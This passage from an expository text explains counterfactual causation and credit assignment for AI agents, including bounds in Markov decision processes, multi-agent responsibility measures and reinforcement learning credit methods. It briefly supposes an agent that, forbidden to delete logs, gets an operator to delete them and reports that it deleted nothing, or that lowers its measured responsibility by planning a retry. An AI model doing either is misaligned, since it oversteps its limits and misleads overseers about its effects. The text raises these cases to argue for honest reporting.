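Lally and colleagues prove that bounds of this form hold for every step of a Markov decision process. Computing the bounds directly requires checking every rule that assigns a next state to each combination of state and action. There are 27 such rules for the three-state system, but 10⁴⁰ for a system with ten states and four actions. Lally and colleagues' formulas avoid this search, and in five test environments they were 4 to 251 times faster than the Gumbel-max method.

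Even if we require stability, the answer for the three-state system can be anything from 0 to 1. Lally and colleagues therefore add an assumption they call counterfactual monotonicity. It means that an observed outcome cannot be less likely in the counterfactual situation than it ordinarily is there, and an outcome that could have happened but didn't cannot be more likely. For the three-state system, this gives exactly 0.4 and 0.6. The range usually narrows less. In the less predictable of two grid worlds, its average width fell from 0.646 with no assumptions to 0.552 with both stability and monotonicity.

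Such assumptions can still make a range look better supported than it is. In the archive example, stability alone narrows the range from 0–100% to exactly 100%, so an agent that reports bounds should state which assumptions it used. The method lets users remove either assumption if an expert thinks it doesn't fit.

### When the success rates are uncertain too

So far we have assumed that we know how often each action succeeds, but in practice we estimate this from a limited number of runs. A later paper from the same group, *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026), replaces each probability with an interval and finds bounds that hold for every probability in the intervals and every compatible causal model.

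Suppose the records show only that route a succeeds on 85% to 95% of nights and route b on 15% to 25%. Given that a succeeded, the chance that b would have succeeded is then between 0% and 29%. The lower bound uses the lowest rate for each route, and the upper bound uses the lowest rate for a and the highest for b. When we knew that the rates were 90% and 20%, the range was 11% to 22%.

If the intervals contain the true probabilities with at least 90% confidence, the counterfactual bounds also contain the true counterfactual probabilities with at least 90% confidence.

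One of their experiments separates the two kinds of uncertainty. They took recorded runs of a poor policy in a grid world and estimated the total reward a better policy would have earned in the same runs. The better policy's true average was 333.

| Runs used to estimate the probabilities | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 | 241 | 389 |
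| True probabilities known | 249 | 387 |

More data brings the bounds closer to 249 and 387 but cannot narrow the range any further, because different causal models fit the same probabilities.

Lally and colleagues also look for the smallest set of changed actions that would have led to a good enough average result under every model within the bounds. They compare this to finding an actual cause in Halpern's sense, which requires knowing both the equations and the context. Under the Gumbel-max model, fewer changes often appeared to be enough. An agent that relied on that model could therefore blame a failure on one action when changing it might not have prevented the failure.

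### What the agent can truthfully say

Pearl's *Probabilities of causation* starts from a common legal standard, under which a plaintiff wins only if the defendant's action was more probably than not the cause of the damage. We can apply the same standard to the agent's choice of route. If route a succeeds on 90% of nights and route b on 20%, the probability that b would have failed tonight is at least 78%. The agent can report that taking route a rather than b probably made the difference, because this is true in every compatible model. If the rates are uncertain, as above, the probability is still at least 71%.

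If each route works half the time, the probability that route b would have worked on a night when route a did could be anything from 0% to 100%. The agent therefore can't support the claim that choosing route a made the difference, or the claim that route b would have worked just as well. It could instead write, "I copied the logs by route a, and the audit ran. Each route works on about half of all nights, and I can't tell whether route b would have worked tonight."

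The records support the frequency in that message, which describes many nights. "There was a 50% chance that route b would have worked tonight" assumes that q is exactly ¼ if it is a claim about what would have happened given that a had succeeded, even though it sounds just as cautious. The success rates are also consistent with other values of q.

The agent may be able to say more by investigating how the routes work. If the server's configuration shows that both depend on one network connection and on nothing else that can fail, model 1 is correct and route b would have worked too. Trying route b the next night doesn't show whether it would have worked the first night, because chance decides the outcome again. Rerunning the agent from the moment before its choice has the same limitation, unless the rerun also restores the state of the network.

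## Outcomes of many steps and several agents

In the log example, the agent made one decision, and everything after it followed a fixed rule or depended on chance. Most runs contain many decisions, and later ones depend on earlier ones. If the agent had left the directory alone at 02:00, it might have noticed the full disk again at 02:20 and deleted the directory then. Other agents and people also respond to what the agent does. We therefore can't change one action and assume the rest of the run would have stayed the same.

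### Tracing back from the final step

One way around this problem is to identify causes without imagining a different run. The situation calculus, a logical language for reasoning about action, describes a history as a sequence of actions. Each action has conditions under which it is possible and rules for what it changes. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv, 2025) uses a definition of causation that works backwards through such a history.

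The search for causes starts with an effect φ that was absent at the beginning and present at the end. The primary cause is the action a that brought φ about, provided that no later action removed φ. Just before a, it must have been true that "a is possible, and φ will hold after a". Whichever earlier action made this true is also a cause, and the search continues from that action.

On the night of the crash, the agent deletes the directory, the job finds nothing to delete, and the audit starts. The audit's start is the primary cause of the crash. We then look for what brought about the condition that the audit could start and would crash if it did. If the audit could have started at any time, this condition held from the moment the agent deleted the directory at 02:00, so the deletion is a cause of the crash. The job is not a cause, because the condition already held when it ran. We don't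 need to know what the job would have done without the deletion, so this method handles preemption without a witness world.

However, the search can go back too far. Suppose the agent deletes the log directory, an operator restores it, and the agent deletes it again. If the delete command works only on an existing directory, the operator made the second deletion possible, so restoring the logs counts as a cause of their loss. If the command runs whether or not the directory exists, the search stops at the second deletion.

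### Possible and certain causes

An agent often knows what it did but not how its environment responded. In 2024, Rostamigiv and colleagues extended the definition of a cause to such cases by separating each action into the agent's part and the environment's reaction. A list of the agent's actions then fits several possible histories, which differ in how the environment reacted. Since we know the effect occurred, we discard every history without it. An action certainly caused the effect if it is a cause in all the remaining histories, and possibly caused it if it is a cause in at least one.

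Khan and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that moves from a safe location to location 1, then location 2, then another safe location. Entering location 1 or 2 may make the robot vulnerable to attack, and it then stays vulnerable. We later learn that the robot is vulnerable, but not when it became vulnerable.

| On entering location 1 | On entering location 2 | Role of the move to 1 | Role of the move to 2 |
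|---|---|---|---|
| becomes vulnerable | would have become vulnerable | primary cause | none |
| becomes vulnerable | would have been safe | primary cause | none |
| stays safe | becomes vulnerable | indirect cause | primary cause |
| stays safe | stays safe | discarded | discarded |

The move to location 1 certainly caused the vulnerability. In the third history it did so indirectly, because the robot could reach location 2 only from location 1. The move to location 2 possibly caused the vulnerability. The final move did not cause it in any history.

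Sometimes an agent can't be certain which of its actions caused an outcome. Suppose it sends two commands to delete the same logs, one after the other, and either could fail without an error message. The logs are now gone, and nothing else could have removed them. The first command may have deleted them, or it may have failed and the second deleted them. The agent can truthfully report that one of its commands deleted the logs, but it can't say which.

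Checking every history soon becomes impractical, since 20 actions with two possible reactions each give more than a million histories. Khan and colleagues instead remove the last action and rewrite the question as an equivalent one about the shorter sequence. They repeat this until the question concerns only the initial situation.

Calling an action a possible cause is a weak claim, because the definition uses no probabilities. The term covers both actions that were almost certainly responsible and actions that had only a tiny chance of being responsible. The method also can't yet represent simultaneous actions, such as two agents sending their delete commands at the same moment.

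### What each agent knew when it acted

Tracing back shows what made an action possible, but not why an agent chose it. In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) include the reasons for each choice in their definition of actual causality. They model several agents that act over time, each seeing only part of the situation. Each agent's information state contains whatever it uses to make its next decision.

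In one example, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water, and will use the second only if the water isn't already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first chance and the victim dies. Without the first poisoning, the assassin would have used the second chance, so the victim survives only if the assassin leaves the water alone both times. Under the but-for test, the cause of death is therefore an odd combination of poisoning the water the first time and not poisoning it the second time.

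Triantafyllou and colleagues start from a but-for cause like this one, which is a set of actions whose values we can choose so as to prevent the outcome, with no smaller part that would be enough. They then divide the set by comparing what each agent knew in the actual world with what it would have known in the witness world:

- **Actual cause:** the actions that agents took with the same information in both worlds.
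- **Contingency:** the actions that agents took with different information in the two worlds. We set these only to show that the others mattered.

At the first chance to poison the water, the assassin knew the same things in both worlds, so the first poisoning is the actual cause. At the second chance, the water was poisoned in one world and clean in the other, so leaving it alone is only the contingency.

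Halpern's 2015 definition gives the same result here, since it lets us hold the second action at its actual value. The definitions disagree about another story. A bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's water rather than the wine, an assassin who sees this poisons the wine, and the victim dies. Under Halpern's definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of death, because if we keep the poison in the wine and move the antidote there, the victim lives. Triantafyllou and colleagues think this is wrong because the assassin would have poisoned whichever drink had no antidote, so the bodyguard had no control over the outcome.

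Their definition excludes the bodyguard's action as a cause by requiring the cause and the contingency together to have no unnecessary parts. Changing the assassin's action would have been enough, so a set that includes both actions is too large. An agent that stores the only copy of the logs on one of two disks is in the bodyguard's position if an intruder sees which disk it chose and erases that disk. Ranking worlds by normality doesn't solve the problem, because a world in which this assassin poisons the drink that contains the antidote is abnormal, and if we exclude such worlds, nothing counts as a cause of death under Halpern's definition.

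If we treat the 03:00 job as an agent that checks whether the directory exists, the log example has the same structure as the assassin's two chances. The deletion at 02:00 is a cause of the crash, with the job's inaction as the contingency. But the earlier story in which a bodyguard's antidote prompts an assassin to add poison also has this structure, so the antidote still counts as a cause of survival. To distinguish the two cases, we need something like a ranking by normality, which Triantafyllou and colleagues say their definition can accommodate.

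### How often the definitions disagree

Triantafyllou and colleagues compared the definitions in a card game for two teams of two. In each round, every player bids a card for a prize, and the team with the higher total wins it. The researchers gave one team fixed rules for choosing cards and looked for what caused it to fail to win. They examined 50 games at each length from four to eight rounds and considered only sets of up to four actions as possible causes.

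Even the outcome of a simple game could have many causes. In one five-round game, every player always bid the card that matched the prize, and the game ended in a 0–0 draw. The new definition gave 19 combinations of a cause and a witness that showed how the team could have won.

In most games where the team took 12 actions, Halpern's definition counted at least two actions as parts of causes even though the player would have had different information in the witness world. The but-for test counted at least three such actions. Most 12-action games had at least 13 causes under Halpern's definition, at least four of which included unnecessary parts.

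These figures show that the definitions often disagree, but not which one is right, because the researchers counted violations of principles they had proposed themselves. They also assumed complete knowledge of the players' rules and the context, and used the Gumbel-max model to handle chance. An agent investigating its own run would rarely know this much about the other agents.

The disagreements also affect how much responsibility each player is assigned. In the most affected games, correcting the causes to fit the researchers' principles changed the two players' degrees of responsibility by a combined 50% to 112%, depending on the measure.

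Triantafyllou and colleagues also changed the measure of responsibility. Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, an assassin with only one chance has a degree of responsibility of 1, while an assassin who would have tried again has a degree of 1/2, because we also have to hold the second attempt fixed. An agent could therefore halve its responsibility for a deletion by planning to try again if the first attempt failed. Their measure prevents this by not counting an agent's own actions among those held fixed, which gives a degree of 1 in both cases. If the second deletion would have come from someone else's scheduled job, the agent's degree is still 1/2.

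The measure can also include every cause an agent took part in, instead of only the one that gives the agent the highest degree of responsibility. In the drawn game, this moved most of the responsibility from one player to the other. One reason was that the second player had three alternative first bids that could have helped win the game, and the first player had two.

### Effects that pass through another agent

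The same outcome can depend on an action in different ways. In *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) consider an AI system that suggests treatments to a clinician, who may override them. A different suggestion might have saved a patient because it was a better treatment, or because it was so poor that the clinician would have overridden it and chosen something else.

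In an example with invented numbers, the AI suggests treatment X, the clinician accepts it, and the patient dies. We want to know what would have happened if the AI had suggested Y. Suppose there was a 0.2 probability that the clinician would have accepted Y and a 0.8 probability that they would have chosen Z instead. Suppose also that this patient's probability of surviving would have been 0.3 on Y and 0.9 on Z.

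| AI's suggestion | Suggestion the clinician responds to | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| X | X | 0 |
| Y | Y | 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.78 |
| X | Y | 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |
| Y | X | 0.3 |

The total effect of suggesting Y is 0.78. To find the clinician-specific effect, we keep the AI's suggestion at X but let the clinician respond as if it had suggested Y. In the 20% of cases where the clinician doesn't intervene, the patient receives X and dies, and in the other 80% the patient receives Z. This gives a clinician-specific effect of 0.72, so nearly all the benefit of suggesting Y would have come from the clinician rejecting it.

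When treatment lasts for several rounds, the calculation compares three worlds:

1. The AI suggests Y, and we record how the clinician responds from then on.
2. Everything happens as it actually did.
3. The AI makes its actual suggestions throughout, but the clinician takes the actions recorded in the first world.

The clinician-specific effect is the difference in outcome between the third world and the second. Triantafyllou and colleagues use three worlds because an older method, which measures effects along chosen paths in a causal graph, compares only two and can give wrong results. For example, suppose a clinician ignores the AI's suggestions and takes over whenever the patient is in critical condition. A different first treatment could change the patient's condition and therefore what the clinician does later. One version of the older method always sets this influence to 0. Another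 includes it, but can also give a nonzero effect through a clinician who never intervenes.

Researchers tested the measure in a simulation of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The AI chose among eight treatments, and the researchers varied how much the clinician trusted it. From failed treatments, they selected 9,197 alternative actions by the AI or the clinician that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. Even at fairly high trust (0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1), the clinician-specific effect was above 0.75 for close to 40% of the AI's alternative actions. The average effect fell as trust rose and reached 0 when the clinician accepted everything, whereas the older method still gave a positive value.

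These results depend on an assumption that no data can test. The researchers rank the possible outcomes of each step and assume that a higher value of a hidden random number never produces a lower-ranked outcome. This assumption leads to the simple model that Oberst and Sontag criticised, in which changing the action can produce an outcome that the change made less likely. The pattern in the sepsis results stayed much the same under five other random rankings. In a second simulation, where the researchers knew the true model, choosing the wrong ranking could make the estimates much less accurate.

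### Splitting an effect between agents and environment

In the invented example, 0.72 of the total effect of 0.78 passes through the clinician. Changing the suggestion to Y and having the clinician accept it, as they accepted X, overestimates the rest. It gives 0.3, and 0.72 + 0.3 = 1.02, which is larger than the total effect. This method counts the full benefit of Y, although the clinician would usually have replaced Y with Z.

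Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, solve this by measuring the second part in reverse. We start in the world where the AI suggests Y and the clinician responds to it. We then change the suggestion back to X but keep the clinician's response. The chance of survival falls from 0.78 to 0.72, a reverse effect of −0.06. In general,

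total effect = effect through all agents' later actions − reverse effect through the environment,

which here is 0.72 − (−0.06) = 0.78. The equation always holds, because both parts use the same intermediate world.

If several agents respond, we also have to divide the first part among them. Their separate effects may not add up to their joint effect. Suppose the clinician's responses alone would have an effect of 0.1, the AI's later responses alone 0.2, and both together 0.5. The clinician adds 0.1 if we count the clinician first and 0.3 if we count the AI first. The clinician's share is the average, 0.2. The AI's share is 0.3 by the same method, so the shares add up to 0.5. In game theory, a share averaged over every order is called a Shapley value. In the sepsis simulation, the separate effects differed from the joint effect by up to 95%, while the Shapley values always added up to it.

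Triantafyllou and colleagues divide the environment's part among the steps according to how much knowing the chance outcome of each step would reduce the uncertainty in the estimate of the reverse effect. A step receives most of this part if knowing its chance outcome would remove most of the uncertainty.

In one simulated case of sepsis, the clinician followed the AI's recommendation to use mechanical ventilation at step 10, and the treatment failed. Using vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) instead would have raised the chance of success by 0.82. Of this, 0.374 passed through later decisions by the AI and the clinician, with the AI accounting for the larger share. The other 0.446 passed through changes in the patient's condition, and nearly all the uncertainty about this part concerned step 13.

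A second experiment used a grid in which two robots collect objects and deliver them for rewards, following instructions from a language model called the planner. In the actual run, both robots picked up pink objects. The researchers then made the second robot disobey and pick up a green one, and the planner responded by sending it to the green delivery point. The decomposition attributed the entire effect that passed through agents to the second robot. It attributed none to the first robot, which didn't react. The planner did react, but none was attributed to it because its instructions couldn't change the grid directly.

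The method assigns the effects of instructions to the agents that carry them out, so an agent that only instructs others would receive a share of 0 however much its instructions mattered. This is a reason not to treat the shares as degrees of responsibility.

### Reporting what others chose to do

Suppose there is no scheduled job. An agent warns an operator that the disk is nearly full, the operator deletes the log directory to make room, and the audit crashes. The operator would not have deleted the directory without the warning. Should the agent report the crash as an effect of its own action?

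Under the but-for test, the warning is a cause of the audit not running, because the audit would have run without it. The 2022 definition by Triantafyllou and colleagues also counts the warning as a cause, along with the operator's deletion. Tracing back through the situation calculus excludes the warning if the operator could have deleted the directory at any time, because the warning didn't make the deletion possible. The agent-specific measure attributes the warning's entire effect on the audit to the operator's response.

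One argument for reporting the crash is that most of an action's effects can come through other people's responses. If agents could leave those responses out of their reports, an agent forbidden to delete logs could get an operator to delete them and truthfully report that it had deleted nothing. Reporting the responses matters most when the warning was false, because the operator then acted on the agent's mistake or deception. The operator also can't fix the warning system without knowing that a warning led to the loss.

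The argument against is that the operator made their own choice. In the earlier example of spilled petrol, the law doesn't treat Anne's negligence as a cause of the fire if Bob lit the petrol out of malice. An agent that counts other people's decisions as its own effects can also take credit it doesn't deserve. If the AI had suggested Y, the clinician had rejected Y and chosen Z, and the patient had survived, the AI could have claimed that its suggestion saved the patient.

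Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest dividing blame according to what each agent could have predicted. In the sepsis case, we might expect the clinician to foresee how a treatment would affect the patient, but not how an unfamiliar AI would respond later. The clinician would then receive 73.5% of the blame, and the remaining 26.5% is the part of the effect that passed through the AI. But a clinician who had worked with the same AI for a year might predict its responses well and deserve all the blame, even though the decision would have had the same effects. Because foresight can differ when the effects are the same, it is a poor basis for deciding which effects to report, even if it is a reasonable one for dividing blame.

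The stronger argument favors including the operator's response and making clear that the operator chose it. The agent could write, "I warned that the disk was nearly full. The operator then deleted the log directory, and the audit crashed because the logs were missing." The agent needs more evidence than the order of events to add that the operator acted *because of* the warning. The operator may already have planned to clear the disk that night, so the agent would have to ask.

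## How learning agents estimate the effects of their own actions

A reinforcement learning algorithm may receive a reward only at the end of a training run, and it must then determine which of the earlier actions to make more likely. Researchers call this credit assignment, which means dividing responsibility for a final result among the actions that came before it. The algorithm has to do this automatically, often over thousands of runs.

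### Crediting everything that follows

Suppose we train an agent to look after the server. At first it decides at random whether to rename a temporary file at 01:00 and whether to copy the logs to an archive at 02:00. The audit runs only if the agent copied the logs, and the agent receives a reward of 1 when the audit runs.

The basic method, an algorithm called REINFORCE, changes the agent's parameters after each run by

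Σ γᵗ × ∇log π(Aₜ | Xₜ) × (Gₜ − V(Xₜ)), summed over all steps t.

Here π(Aₜ | Xₜ) is the probability that the agent takes action Aₜ in situation Xₜ, and ∇log π is the direction in which to change the parameters to make that action more likely. Gₜ is the total reward from step t onwards, and V(Xₜ) is the average total from that situation. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The difference Gₜ − V(Xₜ) is the credit given to the action.

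On a night when the agent renames the file and copies the logs, the audit runs and each action gets a credit of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The method credits an action with all later rewards and no earlier ones. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* describes this as *post hoc ergo propter hoc*, the fallacy of treating whatever follows an event as its result.

The agent still learns the right behaviour eventually. Renaming the file comes before as many failures as successes, so its credit averages zero, while copying the logs gets 0.5 every time. But the credit in any one run is unreliable, and the agent may need very many runs if most of its actions are irrelevant or the reward depends heavily on chance.

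### Using hindsight to hold outside factors constant

In an example from the same paper, Alice plays football with children she has never met. She plays badly, but her teammate Megan is very good and scores the winning goal. REINFORCE would make all of Alice's actions more likely, including her mistakes. Subtracting the average result doesn't help, because Alice didn't know how good Megan was and expected only an even chance of winning.

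Counterfactual credit assignment solves this by adding information from later in the run, written Φₜ, to the average:

credit = Gₜ − V(Xₜ, Φₜ).

Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −1, and teams with a player like Megan win 90% of their games. Before the game, the expected result is 0, so a win gives each of Alice's actions a credit of 1. Once we know how good Megan is, the expected result is 0.8 and the credit falls to 0.2.

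This works only if Φₜ is independent of the action, given the situation in which the agent took it. Megan's ability meets this condition because nothing Alice did affected it. The half-time score does not, because Alice's pass could have led to a goal. If it did and we included the score in Φₜ, the expected result would already reflect the benefit of her pass, and the pass would get too little credit. When the condition holds, the average update is the same as in REINFORCE, and the average squared credit is no larger.

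Researchers can sometimes choose Φₜ by hand. In the video game StarCraft II, for example, it can be an opponent's private observations. When they can't, the algorithm has to learn which later information predicts the result without revealing the agent's action. In the server example, a suitable Φₜ might be whether the network was working that night.

An ordinary estimate of an action's value averages over all the ways the night might go. Conditioning on Φₜ restricts that average to nights with the same Φₜ as this one, which brings the estimate closer to a counterfactual. The estimate still averages over whatever Φₜ does not specify, and the data may not determine what would have happened on this particular night.

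### Splitting the result into skill and luck

A second approach keeps the outside factors in the calculation and attributes part of the result to them. *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) starts with the example of two people who each buy a lottery ticket. One wins a million dollars, but both had the same expected winnings, so choosing the winning numbers was not a better decision.

They treat chance as the choices of an imaginary second agent called nature. After each action, nature picks the next state with the environment's usual probabilities. The total reward G of a run is then

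G = V(s₀) + Σ γᵗ × [A(sₜ, aₜ) + γ × B(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)].

V(s₀) is the agent's average result from the starting state. A, the advantage, is the expected result after the chosen action minus the expected result of the agent's usual behaviour in that state. B is the value of the state that followed minus the average value of the states that might have followed. Pan and Schölkopf call A skill and B luck.

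Suppose the agent copies the logs on half of all nights, copying works 80% of the time, and the audit runs only if the copy arrives. The average reward is then 0.4. Without discounting, the formula gives:

| What happened | Average result | Skill | Luck | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the agent copied the logs and the copy arrived | 0.4 | +0.4 | +0.2 | 1 |
| the agent copied the logs and the copy failed | 0.4 | +0.4 | −0.8 | 0 |
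| the agent did not copy the logs | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The decision to copy the logs scores 0.4 whether or not the copy arrives. The score is useful for training because copying is the better choice on average, but it doesn't measure actual causation. On a night when the copy fails, the decision still gets positive credit even though it didn't help the audit.

To estimate the three parts, Pan and Schölkopf look for values whose sum is as close as possible to the rewards in recorded runs. They require A to average zero over the agent's usual actions and B to average zero over nature's possible choices. The recorded runs can come from an agent that behaves differently, and the solution is unique if every possible transition had some chance of appearing in them. The probabilities of nature's choices are usually unknown, so the algorithm has to learn an approximate model of them.

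### Averaging over combinations of actions

Both methods assess one action at a time, although an action's contribution can depend on later ones. For example, copying the logs may be useless unless the agent later tells the audit program where to find the copy. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) therefore replace combinations of actions. They use the Shapley value to divide credit among one agent's actions at different steps, much as Triantafyllou and colleagues used it to divide an effect among several agents.

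For any set Z of actions, they define its contribution as f(Z) = Y − Y_Z, where Y is the actual total reward and Y_Z is the total after replacing the actions in Z. The credit for the action at step t is

φₜ = Σ w(Z) × [f(Z with t added) − f(Z)], summed over all sets Z that leave out t.

The weights w(Z) average over every order in which we could replace the actions. For a run with T actions, w(Z) = |Z|! × (T − |Z| − 1)! / T!, where |Z| is the number of actions in Z.

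To find Y_Z, a simulator restarts the run from its first state. At each step in Z, it draws a new action from a baseline policy, which during training is the agent's own current policy. At the other steps, it repeats the original action if the state matches the original run, and otherwise lets the agent choose again. It reuses the original chance outcome if the state and action match, and otherwise draws a new one. Trying every set of steps is impossible in a long run, so the algorithm samples a few sets, sometimes only one per run.

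### A task with a skill branch and a luck branch

Li and colleagues test this on a task in which the first of about 100 actions selects one of two branches. On the skill branch, the last action determines whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a fair coin flip determines the reward, whatever the agent does. The actions in between have no effect on either branch.

They argue that the last action should get no credit on the luck branch. On the skill branch, the first and last actions should both get more credit in a successful run than the corresponding actions on the luck branch. REINFORCE fails here. If the agent acts at random, the average reward is 0.5, so REINFORCE gives every action in a successful skill run a credit of about 0.5, including those that did nothing.

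We can calculate the Shapley credits for a version with no discounting, in which the agent chooses at random and the coin lands as soon as the agent enters the luck branch. In a successful skill run, redrawing only the first action keeps the agent in the skill branch half the time, with a reward of 1, and otherwise sends it to the luck branch, with an average reward of 0.5. The overall average is 0.75, so f = 0.25. Redrawing only the last action gives f = 0.5, and redrawing both also gives 0.5. The first action therefore adds 0.25 if we redraw it first and nothing if we redraw it second, so its credit is the average, 0.125. The last action adds 0.5 if we redraw it first and 0.25 if we redraw it second, so its credit is 0.375.

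| Run | Reward | Shapley credit, first action | Shapley credit, last action | Advantage, first action | Advantage, last action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| skill branch, right last action | 1 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.5 |
| skill branch, wrong last action | 0 | −0.125 | −0.375 | 0 | −0.5 |
| luck branch, coin wins | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| luck branch, coin loses | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The advantage of the first action is always 0, because a random agent earns 0.5 on average on either branch. Li and colleagues report that only their method gave the first action more credit in the skill run than in the luck run. On the luck branch, only their method and the advantage gave the last action zero credit. Hindsight credit assignment, an older method, estimates from the final state how likely each earlier action was. It fails here because both branches end with the same observation.

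In the simple version, the first action gets more credit for a successful skill run than for a luck run only if we average over the coin tosses. After a winning toss, choosing the luck branch gets 0.25, twice as much as choosing the skill branch in a successful run. This is reasonable as a judgment about a single run, since the agent did gain by being on the luck branch when the coin came up heads, but the credit still includes luck.

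The rule for redrawing chance can also credit an action that has no effect. If the coin toss comes after the last action instead, changing that action makes the simulator toss again. The same calculation then gives the last action about 0.19 after a winning toss and −0.19 after a losing one, so its credit is zero only on average.

Li and colleagues also claim that every action that caused the reward gets some credit. They argue that at least one term in the sum is not zero, but the terms can cancel. Suppose the other branch always gives a reward of 0.75 instead of one decided by a coin toss. In a successful skill run, the first action adds 0.125 if we replace it first and −0.125 if we replace it second. Its credit is therefore zero, even though choosing the other branch would have reduced the reward from 1 to 0.75.

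### How noise changes the results

To see whether better credit assignment leads to faster learning, Li and colleagues trained agents with their method and ten others, including REINFORCE and counterfactual credit assignment. They repeated this 50 times in each condition, with up to 3,000 runs of the task each time. Without added noise, several of the other methods matched or slightly outperformed theirs. They attribute their method's shortfall to sampling only one combination of actions per run.

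They then added random noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward. If all 100 steps give a reward, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of about 30, while the best results on the two branches differ by only 0.5. Every other method got worse, and the Shapley method outperformed them all. REINFORCE and PPO, a widely used method from the same family, failed to learn the task.

The Shapley method is less affected by noise because much of the noise cancels when it subtracts one run from the other. If it changes an irrelevant action in the middle, the simulator redraws the noise for that step and reuses the original noise for every other step. The noise cancels much less when the changed action sends the agent to a different branch, because nothing after that point matches the original run.

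With one sampled combination, the method doubles the number of simulated steps in each training run, although the agent needed at most a quarter as many runs. In another task, where the agent had to make up to 25 correct choices in a row, the method used 16 combinations per run. It needed fewer runs than the other methods, but not less simulation in total. The method also requires a simulator that can return to earlier states.

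The credit an action gets also depends on the baseline policy it is compared with. In a small grid world, an agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal in 13 steps. If the baseline acts randomly, nearly every step gets similar credit. But with a baseline that walks straight towards the goal and ignores walls, the steps after the door get almost none, because that policy would have taken them anyway.

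### Measuring whether the agent could have an effect

We can ask whether the agent was able to affect something at all, which avoids dividing up the reward. *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius, 2021) applies this approach to robots that move objects. A robot arm can push an object only when it is close enough, and early in training it rarely is. Knowing when it can have an effect helps the robot choose where to explore and which experiences to learn from.

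They measure the influence of the agent's action on object j in state s by

Cʲ(s) = the average over actions a of KL( P(s′ⱼ | s, a) ‖ P(s′ⱼ | s) ).

Here s′ⱼ is the object's next state, and KL is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The formula compares our prediction for the object when we know the action with our prediction when we don't. If knowing the action never changes the prediction, the influence is 0. Suppose an agent with permission to delete the log directory is equally likely to delete it or leave it alone, and nothing else can affect the directory in the next minute. Its influence is then 1 bit, whether or not it deletes the directory. Without permission, its influence is 0.

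Seitzer and colleagues considered testing whether a particular action caused an outcome by comparing the outcome with what would normally have happened. But the normal outcome can be hard to compute because it depends on what everyone else does, and some agents have no action that amounts to not interfering. They therefore used the but-for test, which counts an action as a cause if a different action would have changed the outcome. For example, if an arm moves away from a nearby object, the test counts that movement as a cause of the object staying where it is, because the object would have moved if the arm had pushed it. Every action in that state counts as a cause, so they use the test only to identify states in which the agent has influence.

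Their measure identified these states well in two simulated tasks. On a scale where 1 means that every state with influence ranks above every state without it, the measure scored 0.98 and 0.96, compared with 0.78 and 0.77 for checking whether the robot was touching the object. In the second task, however, the correct answers used for scoring came from a rule of thumb about how far the arm could move in one step.

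### Why the trained agent can't report these estimates

All these estimates influence what the agent learns, but they don't give it statements it can later repeat. A credit of 0.375 changes the agent's parameters so that the action becomes somewhat more likely in similar situations, but the update adds no readable record of the credit or the run it came from. After training, the agent may reliably copy the logs before an audit without being able to explain what copying them achieved on any particular night.

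An agent can learn good behaviour without accurate credit estimates. Counterfactual credit assignment gives the same average update as REINFORCE, and Li and colleagues prove that exact Shapley credits do too. Better estimates make learning faster and more reliable, but they don't change which behaviour is best. An agent could therefore learn to act perfectly from credits that were wrong in almost every run, so its success is not evidence that it can identify its own effects.

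The training algorithm may also use information that the agent never sees, such as an opponent's private observations or a simulator's replays. The credits also concern training runs rather than the night of the crash, so the agent still has to examine what happened that night and judge for itself whether its deletion crashed the audit before reporting that it did.

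## How well language models judge causes

To explain its effects after a run, an agent has to read a record of events and work out what caused what. Researchers test this skill by asking language models causal questions about short descriptions. They score the answers against what most people say or a formal rule, and a model can do well by one standard and badly by the other.

### How people judge causes

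Gerstenberg (2024) argues in *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* that people judge causes by imagining what would have happened otherwise. In his group's experiments, participants watched animated balls collide. Some rated whether ball A caused ball B to go through a gate, and others rated whether B would have missed the gate without A. Across 18 clips, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.96.

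In one pair of clips, A knocked B away from the gate in the same way, but in one clip an obstacle would have stopped B anyway. Participants said A prevented B from going through in the clip without the obstacle, but not in the other. Because the collisions were identical, the difference in their answers must come from what they thought would have happened without A.

Eye movements support this explanation. When people answered a causal question, about a quarter of their rapid eye movements ended near the path B would have taken without A, compared with 8% when people only had to say where B went.

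Gerstenberg models this process as a series of noisy mental simulations. If B misses the gate in three out of four simulations without A, the model gives a 75% probability that A caused B to go through. This works less well for preemption, as in a clip where A knocks a third ball into the gate just before B would have done so. Participants gave A the highest possible ratings, although the ball would have gone in without it. The model partly explains this with a second test of whether a slight change to A would have changed exactly how the ball went in. But A fails the main test, so the model predicts a lower rating than people gave.

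People also take intentions into account. In another experiment, participants held an agent responsible for blocking someone's path when it had meant to, even though another obstacle would have blocked the path anyway.

### Agreement with human majorities

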